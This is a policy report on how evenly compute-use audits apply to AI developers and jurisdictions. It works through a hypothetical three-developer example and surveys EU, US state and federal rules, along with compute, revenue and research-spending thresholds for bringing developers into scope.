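# How evenly compute-use audits apply to AI developers and jurisdictions

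## What compute-use audits check, and what it means to apply them evenly

A compute-use audit is an outside check of how much computing power an AI developer or a cloud customer used, and for what purpose. Compute here means the computing work that chips do to train or run AI models. Researchers and advisory bodies have proposed such audits for both domestic regulation and international agreements. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical means of confirming them.

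### Compute and who holds it

A developer uses compute mainly for training and inference. In training, chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well on a large body of data. In inference, chips run the model to answer questions, write code or do other work for users. Both need AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. A data centre for the most advanced models houses tens of thousands of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the buildings and chips cost so much up front that many developers rent computing time from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

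AI developers often use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison), and OpenAI owned very little of that. Anthropic also rents most of what it uses. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips.

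Audits count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Total FLOP measures an amount of compute, while FLOP per second measures a rate, and it is easy to confuse them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of chips rated at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would perform that many in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed. Real clusters take longer because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

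The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons for auditors to start from compute. A large training run needs many chips in one or a few places, which makes it easier to detect than a dataset or an algorithm. Chips can't be copied like files, and engineers can measure what chips do. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and the board puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%. Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

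An inspector with access to five owners could locate most of the chips and still not know who had used them. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories.

### Three questions about compute

Laws that set a compute threshold for models depend on how much compute went into a model, and that figure varies enormously with what one counts. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reconstructed the whole computing history of a single speech model, Moshi. Training the final versions took less than 4% of the total. Designing the architecture and tuning its settings took 71%, and the safety analyses and ablation studies (which remove one component to see what it contributed) in Moshi's white paper took another 11%. An auditor who counts everything would report a figure more than 25 times as large as an auditor who counts only the final training.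 A frontier model may have a different ratio, though Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024, when research and experiments used more of the company's R&D compute than final training runs did. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all compute that the developer uses upstream of the finished system, because a narrower definition lets developers leave out work that was integral to it.

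A different question is how a developer as a whole divides its compute among training, research, safety work and serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track this split. It rates this as moderately to highly feasible because companies probably already monitor their compute closely to control costs. The main difficulty it identifies is sorting the uses into categories.

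Later evidence suggests that the difficulty is serious. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reviews Anthropic's disclosures, including the registration statement it filed in October 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more covered research, model development, internal use and free users, which the filing does not separate. Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its estimate that safety work took about 6% of research compute comes from one week of best-effort labels. An auditor could confirm the 27% figure from financial records, but there is currently almost nothing to audit for the 6% estimate.

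Better logs would help only up to a point, because even with a complete record of which chips ran which experiment, someone would still have to decide what the experiment was for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, uses "safety research" to cover making models pursue their developers' intended goals, studying what happens inside them, and testing them. Some of that work also makes models more capable. There is also not yet much of a rule to check against. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

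Finally, audits check how much compute a cloud provider supplied to each customer. The auditor can use the provider's billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that these are probably enough to establish the type of a workload (large-scale training or inference, for instance) and the amount of compute it consumed. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results come from settings where nobody was disguising their work, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who do. The provider's records also omit chips that a developer keeps on its own premises, and a customer who spreads a project over several providers looks smaller in each provider's records.

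### The evaluation audit

None of these figures shows whether a model is dangerous. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) generally favours compute as a regulatory target, but concedes that it does not track every risk or precisely indicate how harmful a model may be. Two models with the same FLOP count can differ in their data, their safeguards and who has access to them. According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider cannot currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

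An evaluation audit is an outside check of a developer's models, safeguards and safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rigorous third-party verification based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditors it describes would examine how a company handles misuse, unintended behaviour and the theft of its models, and would cover both its public products and the systems it runs only internally.

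The two audits are complementary, which is why proposals often pair them. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so it works best as a prompt for closer scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an industry body, suggests using training compute as one of several triggers for evaluating a model directly. An evaluator who tests every model the company presents can't tell from the tests alone whether there is another model, but compute records can give reason to suspect one. If a developer's chips could have delivered 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and its declared models and services account for 6 × 10²⁶, an inspector has a reason to ask about the other 40%. Brundage and colleagues therefore include compute allocation in the non-public information that the auditors they propose should see.

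### Four parts of evenness

People who call an audit regime unfair can mean quite different things. Splitting evenness into four parts helps, because a regime can be even in one and badly uneven in another.

*Coverage* means who is in scope. Heim and colleagues warn that a company that owns its data centres could escape a duty on cloud customers by describing its own use as internal. Location can also leave a gap, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that EU and US rules would not reach a model whose developer trains and offers it only in other jurisdictions.

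*Measurement* is how one counts compute. Ordinary differences in bookkeeping can make it uneven, even when no one intends to deceive. When another company sells products that run on a developer's models, the compute could be counted under either company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that Anthropic books all of the revenue from such products and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Epoch follows each company's own description, and estimates that this choice may change its compute figures by around 10–25%.

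*Treatment* covers how often inspectors visit and how thoroughly they check. *Consequence* covers the publication and penalties that follow an inspection. The advocacy group ARI holds that the consequences of noncompliance cannot be subject to "political whims". Enforcement is selective when officials punish one developer but spare another in a similar position, and nothing in the rule justifies the difference.

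Applying audits evenly could mean treating every developer identically, with the same form, the same number of inspection days and the same fine. It could also mean treating like cases alike, which permits different treatment where developers differ in a relevant way. These two standards often give different results. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of assurance for frontier AI in general. As a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend a higher level, with more access to internal information and less reliance on the company's word. This is not identical treatment. Whether it treats like cases alike depends on whether closeness to the state of the art is a relevant difference, which a leading company with an excellent safety record might well dispute.

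One advantage of identical treatment is that anyone can check it. If a regulator may treat unlike cases differently, someone has to judge which cases are unlike, and favouritism can influence that judgment.

### One rule, three developers

Suppose a country requires any developer that offers a model there to declare the FLOP of the model's final training run if it exceeds 10²⁵, to host one inspector for ten working days a year, and to pay $10 million if the declaration proves false. The rule covers three invented developers. Halden is a large company with its own data centres, Pell is a small one that rents from a cloud provider, and Sorrel works abroad and offers its model in the country.

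| | Halden | Pell | Sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own, in the country | Rented from one cloud provider in the country | Its own, abroad |
| All compute used in the year | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Final training run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Share of compute that it declares | 2.5% | 30% | 10% |
| Staff | 4,000 | 60 | 900 |

Coverage is less even than it looks. All three are in scope, but Sorrel can leave at any time by withdrawing its model from this one market, and it can then go on training at home as before.

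On paper, Pell and Halden are measured the same way, but the declaration covers 30% of Pell's computing and 2.5% of Halden's. Some figures are also harder to check than others. The inspector can compare Pell's declaration with the cloud provider's invoices. Halden uses its own computers, so it has no invoices, only its own logs. Sorrel's logs are in a country where the inspector has no right of entry.

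Every developer is inspected for ten days, but relative to the compute being inspected, Pell's inspection is fifty times as long as Halden's. If ten employees have to be present, that is one in six of Pell's staff and one in 400 of Halden's. Sorrel's inspection amounts to ten days of video calls. The $10 million fine might put Pell out of business but would hardly affect Halden, and the country can collect it from Sorrel only if Sorrel keeps assets there.

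So the developer with the least compute faces the closest scrutiny and the heaviest penalty, although nobody drafting the rule intended this. Every fix involves treating the three developers differently. The country could require Halden to keep accounts as if its data-centre division were a cloud provider and its AI laboratory a customer, similar to what Heim and colleagues propose for companies that supply their own compute. Only companies like Halden would have this duty, and dividing compute between uses would take judgment. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, other internal projects and outside cloud customers. Uncertainty over that split is one reason its estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

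The country could also scale inspection to compute. Matching Pell's inspector-days per unit of compute would take 500 inspector-days a year at Halden, about two people working full time, and 125 at Sorrel, which is affordable. But Halden will object that its model and Sorrel's took the same compute to train, and that the rule applies to models. The country would have to reply that the rule should apply to developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar case for regulation that covers a developer's activities as a whole and might apply above a certain annual spending on AI research or compute. Halden has a fair complaint about its extra 375 days if the country compares models, but not if it compares developers, because Halden has four times Sorrel's compute and would get four times the inspection.

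## Which developers existing laws and agreements cover

The three invented developers used between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in their final training runs, so all three exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but fall short of the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use. Halden used far more than 10²⁶ FLOP over the whole year, but the state definitions include only the compute used to train a model and later modify it. The compute Halden used to serve customers therefore doesn't count toward the state threshold, and the compute it used on failed experiments probably doesn't either.

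These are the main regimes in the EU and the United States as of December 2026. Only Illinois legally requires a regular audit, and that audit is not about compute.

| Regime | Who it covers | Trigger | What someone checks | Who checks | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers with models on the EU market | Heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documents and, if needed, the model | The Commission's AI Office | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
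| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10²⁶ operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | No audit; developers publish and report | Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No audit; developers publish, report and file a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
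| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Compliance with safety-framework and transparency duties | An auditor that the developer hires | Act from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Offering AI audits in California | Auditors' independence, methods and expertise | Government Operations Agency | Compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
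| Executive order of June 2026 | Developers that take part | Choice of the NSA's director | Models before release | Federal government | June 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Signature | Internal safety controls | An external auditor that the company picks | Auditor by 31 December 2026 | None in the Accord |

### The EU

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and heavier ones if the model poses systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the European Commission. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists the heavier duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity.

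The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers now as a series of escalating steps. The Office can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are unsatisfactory, or if the Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model, appoint outside experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission imposes the fines itself, which should help make enforcement more even than that of the EU's data-protection law, which 27 national regulators have enforced inconsistently.

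The Office can evaluate providers but does not have to audit them every year, so it may never evaluate a provider whose documents satisfy it. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and will continue them alongside its formal powers.

The regime treats providers differently for two reasons other than compute. The first is whether they signed the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies can expect more requests and will have to supply more detail. According to Christoph, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, and Meta was the most prominent company that had not. The second is when their models reached the market. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models put on the market before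 2 August 2025 into compliance, while newer models have no grace period. If two models with the same FLOP count were released a week apart, on either side of the 2025 date, the newer one may be open to enforcement today and the older one not for another eight months. Transitional periods are normal, and this one ends soon, but it does benefit providers with older models.

### Three states with one definition

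California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly identical words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or begins to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

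The California Legislature's *SB 53* places most of its duties on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have far fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier safety law in the country,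 and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter version in 2024.

The final version of New York's law is closer to California's than the original was. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a "pro rata" share of the office's costs. The Act does not specify how to calculate the shares. If they are based on revenue, Google would pay most of the costs, but if they are equal, a company just over the $500 million threshold would pay as much as Google.

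Legislators in both states considered mandatory audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. In New York, the bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

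Mondaq (2026) compares the three states' laws and concludes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which includes practically every major developer in the world. It counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Laws that now cover a few very rich companies could cover a far more varied group within one or two legislative cycles, although the revenue threshold will keep many of those developers out of the top tier.

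The state laws may not last in their current form. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* notes that a presidential executive order suggested several ways to challenge such laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois was the first state to enact the audit requirement that the other two had dropped. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

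Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the section containing the framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. In this report's terms, this is an evaluation audit, and a fairly procedural one. The required contents do not include how much compute the developer used or how it divided that compute between uses.

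The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist on security measures such as review on its own premises or a ban on taking notes. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted, so officials will generally know less than the auditor about why a company passed.

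A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and 0.002% for one that brings in $50 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would come to €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover, and Christoph puts the figure for Alphabet, Google's parent, at over €9 billion. One advantage of a flat cap is that nobody can adjust it for a company they dislike, but the largest developers could treat a missed audit as a minor expense. Publicity may deter them more, since a company with customers in regulated industries probably would not want a state attorney general to announce that it had refused an audit.

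The Act also lets a developer comply by instead meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. That standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own, so a voluntary agreement with no auditing standards would be unlikely to qualify.

### California's rules for auditors

California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors. Neither law requires any developer to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's (2026) guide to the two laws.

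From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone in California from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above this, in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as Independent Verification Organizations. Developers have some reason to hire one, because an audit under the statute is relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from a model.

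On 18 September the governor ordered state officials to move faster. Criteria for the voluntary tier are now due by 1 May 2027. Mondaq's guide gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the due date for the register of auditors, so auditors may want to check the order itself. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, including placing auditors inside frontier companies.

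A compute-use audit probably would not count as a covered AI audit. The definition covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, but an outside engineer who counts the operations in a training run is checking whether the law applies. California could therefore regulate AI auditors closely and still have no rules for people who audit compute.

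### The voluntary federal layer

Federal policy in 2026 has relied on companies' consent. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release. According to Mondaq's comparison of the states, the order set no compute figure for the models it covers and left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which ones qualify. An official can respond to a surprising model faster than a legislature can, but a developer can't tell from the order alone whether its next model will be covered, and a competitor can't check whether the director has treated both companies alike.

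The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review goes through the four layers of controls in this one-page document:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
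3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The Accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. It does not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how to test, or whether anything must be published. Each signatory can therefore fulfil the third layer in its own way, and two companies could both truthfully report successful external audits that had almost nothing in common.

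The White House added some dates at a meeting on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to hold the board committee's meeting to review compliance by that date. CNA's list of participants includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list.

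Several large developers did not sign the Accord. They include Amazon and Mistral AI, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Microsoft, one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. No Chinese developer signed the Accord either. The White House chose whom to invite, so readers can infer little from any one absence. Meta signed the Accord after declining the EU's Code. A developer's position in this layer therefore depends on which documents it has signed.

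The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly welcomes the Accord, raises the case of a new frontier laboratory that never signs it. A court might treat the Accord as an industry standard that applies to everyone, but that would take litigation. Cato adds that the FTC could act against a signatory that breaks a public promise. If so, the agreement creates legal risk only for the companies that signed it, which is backwards for a safety measure. Cato also worries that the Accord does not limit what the government may do to a company it considers in breach.

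Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the Accord leaves legislation for later and says only that codifying the steps may make sense "over time". One candidate, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was still before Congress on 26 October 2026. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest AI companies to undergo independent audits, publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. Auditors would determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

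### Who checks the compute figure

All four statutes with a compute threshold use the size of a training run to help determine which developers have duties, but none requires anyone outside the company to verify that size. Each developer counts its own operations and decides whether it is covered. This is consistent with Ansari's finding that the EU, the US and the UK each relied on developers' figures. The June order and the Accord don't use compute to determine coverage, so they add no check of it.

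The gap is worst at the threshold, as in Illinois. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's original training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the Act applies. If the company leaves out the reinforcement learning, by mistake or on purpose, it counts only 9 × 10²⁵, concludes that it has no frontier model, and hires no auditor. Only an auditor would have a right to see the company's records, and that right depends on the same figure the auditor would need to check.

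If the company reported a wrong FLOP count, it might not have broken a rule about truthfulness. The state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the safety framework. A FLOP count doesn't explicitly address either, though a prosecutor could argue that a wrong one implies something about both.

No regime here is a true exception, but some come close. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models above or below 10²⁵ FLOP, so unlike the Illinois auditor, it does not need the developer to concede first that its model is above the threshold. Its powers look broad enough to cover training records. It is less clear whether the office will use them to reconstruct a compute figure, since Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small.

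Illinois's auditor has a narrower basis for examining compute records. To check whether a developer published a report for every new frontier model, the auditor needs a complete list of those models, and which models belong on it depends on compute. A diligent auditor could argue that the compute records of a model just under the compute threshold are reasonably necessary. This argument would work only at companies that already admit to having at least one frontier model, and an auditor who simply accepted the company's list could still meet the Act's terms.

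The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are more promising. Both statutes require the statement to include ownership, addresses and contacts, along with any other information the responsible office requires. Officials might therefore be able to add training compute without new legislation, and New York's office can also consider further reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois penalizes false information in the statement at $1,000 a day until the company corrects it, so a false compute figure would carry at least a small penalty.

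California has come closest to recognising the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Its first report could recommend a different measure or a way to check the current one.

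None of this shows whether China or South Korea requires compute audits, or whether the United Kingdom imposes any audit duty. A company active in any of these countries would need to check local law.

### What the regimes leave out

Governments that train their own models are outside the Illinois and New York laws, because both define a developer as a "person" and limit that term to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies. A contractor that trains a model for the armed forces is still a developer. However, all three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from what counts as catastrophic risk, so the contractor's safety framework need not cover how the military uses the model. An inspector trying to account for every large cluster would therefore lack information about government computing, possibly a large amount of it.

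New York also exempts Empire AI, a publicly supported research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. California has no broad exemption of that kind. The difference matters little as long as no university trains models at 10²⁶ FLOP. It could matter if a company ran a very large project through a university partner, because the exemption depends on the institution and the research purpose and has no compute limit.

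State laws partly cover models that a company uses only internally. A model meets the state definitions once its training passes 10²⁶ operations, even if no one outside the company ever uses it, and large developers must assess the risks of internal use. But the duty to publish a report begins only when a developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party, so the public may never learn that an internal model exists. The EU duties that Wilson Sonsini describes apply to models on the market, so they appear not to cover purely internal models.

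The Illinois and New York laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Both laws define deployment as making a model available for use, modification and copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

The three state laws also do not treat a cloud provider as a frontier developer unless it trains a frontier model itself. A provider that rents out 100,000 chips for another company's training run has no duty to report the run, although its invoices are the best independent evidence of the run's size. Nvidia signed the Accord, but this does not fill the gap, because the Accord is about the safety of a company's own models.

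Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have fewer duties. A start-up could raise $10 billion from investors, train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have almost no sales. It would have the short list of duties that apply to every frontier developer, but it would owe no safety framework and no Illinois audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. If a large company controlled the start-up, the parent's revenue would count too, but the revenue of a minority investor without control would not. The civil penalties for reporting failures and false statements in Illinois and New York apply only to *large* frontier developers, so those states would have little means of enforcing even the start-up's short list of duties. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need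 another law.

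## Choosing the threshold that brings a developer into scope

The Illinois audit would not cover a start-up that trains a huge model but sells almost nothing, or a company with billions in sales whose models stay just under 10²⁶ FLOP. Both gaps come from the coverage threshold, the value above which a rule applies to a developer or model. Legislators can base the threshold on a model's training compute, the company's revenue, its research spending or the measured capability of its models. They can also let an official name the developers in scope.

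### Training compute of a model

A compute threshold covers every model whose training used more than a fixed number of operations. The Institute for Law & AI lists several practical advantages. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The measure is objective, so two people with the same logs and the same counting rules should reach the same answer. Training runs above the threshold cost millions of dollars, so it spares small companies and universities. It also takes little work to apply, because an official needs only one number for each model and has almost no discretion once the law has set the threshold.

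Early estimates let duties begin before a model is finished. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

One argument against a compute threshold is that it can drift from its purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this happens easily because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better methods are one cause of drift. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years; at the fastest, it would take less than that within one year.

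Another cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the smaller model can keep much of the stronger one's performance, so its own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do.

Developers can also spend compute after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data, or when someone uses the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives an illustrative, unmeasured example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a real case of this kind, OpenAI's o1-mini, which was a small reasoning model that could outperform many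 frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

A developer can easily stay under a compute threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model, reusing parts of existing models, or training with less compute and using more at inference. Developers also do these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator can't infer evasion just because a model falls below the threshold.

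There is also no agreement on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give a figure for the compute above which training would be prohibited, and those figures range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden harmless models, while one at the frontier may come too late for some dangerous capabilities.

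### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025. Only two entries, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch marks the second estimate as speculative.

These figures are rough. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no number for eight models. Where developers disclose too little, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch used it to estimate Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the true figure could easily be below the EU's threshold.

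The number of models above the threshold will grow quickly if past trends continue, but forecasts of how quickly vary widely. The projections for 10²⁶ FLOP that Mondaq cites match the median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its conservative scenario has 10 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its aggressive scenario has 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses a different method and projects 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models, so they leave out obscure and secret ones.

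A regulator that planned to inspect every covered model would need a much larger staff within a few years. The number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company often trains several.

### Company revenue

A revenue threshold covers companies whose sales exceed a set amount, such as the $500 million that separates large frontier developers from the rest in the three state laws. Financial auditors already check revenue, and officials have little room for judgment in applying the threshold. The companies it covers can usually afford to comply.

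Revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building. A revenue threshold tends to miss start-ups funded by investors and developers that give their models away. It would also cover supermarkets unless the rule had a second condition about AI. A developer near the threshold could stay under it by delaying a contract from December to January or letting a partner book the sale. The state laws count affiliates' revenue, which prevents the simplest way of avoiding the threshold, splitting the company in two.

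### Research spending, and the case for regulating companies

In a Carnegie Endowment proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating AI developers as a whole instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

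They accept that the law has to use proxies, but they argue that training compute is a bad one and getting worse, and that nobody has found a better one among the properties of models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from a model's properties. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which exceeds the threshold alone. Even a carefully drafted rule about individual large models would miss all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in their own processes. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one product at a time, because a drug that has shipped usually can't become more dangerous through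 its manufacturer's later actions.

Regulating companies also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published summary of training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI may not owe a second summary unless Sol differs enough to count as a separate model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, whether or not they counted as separate models.

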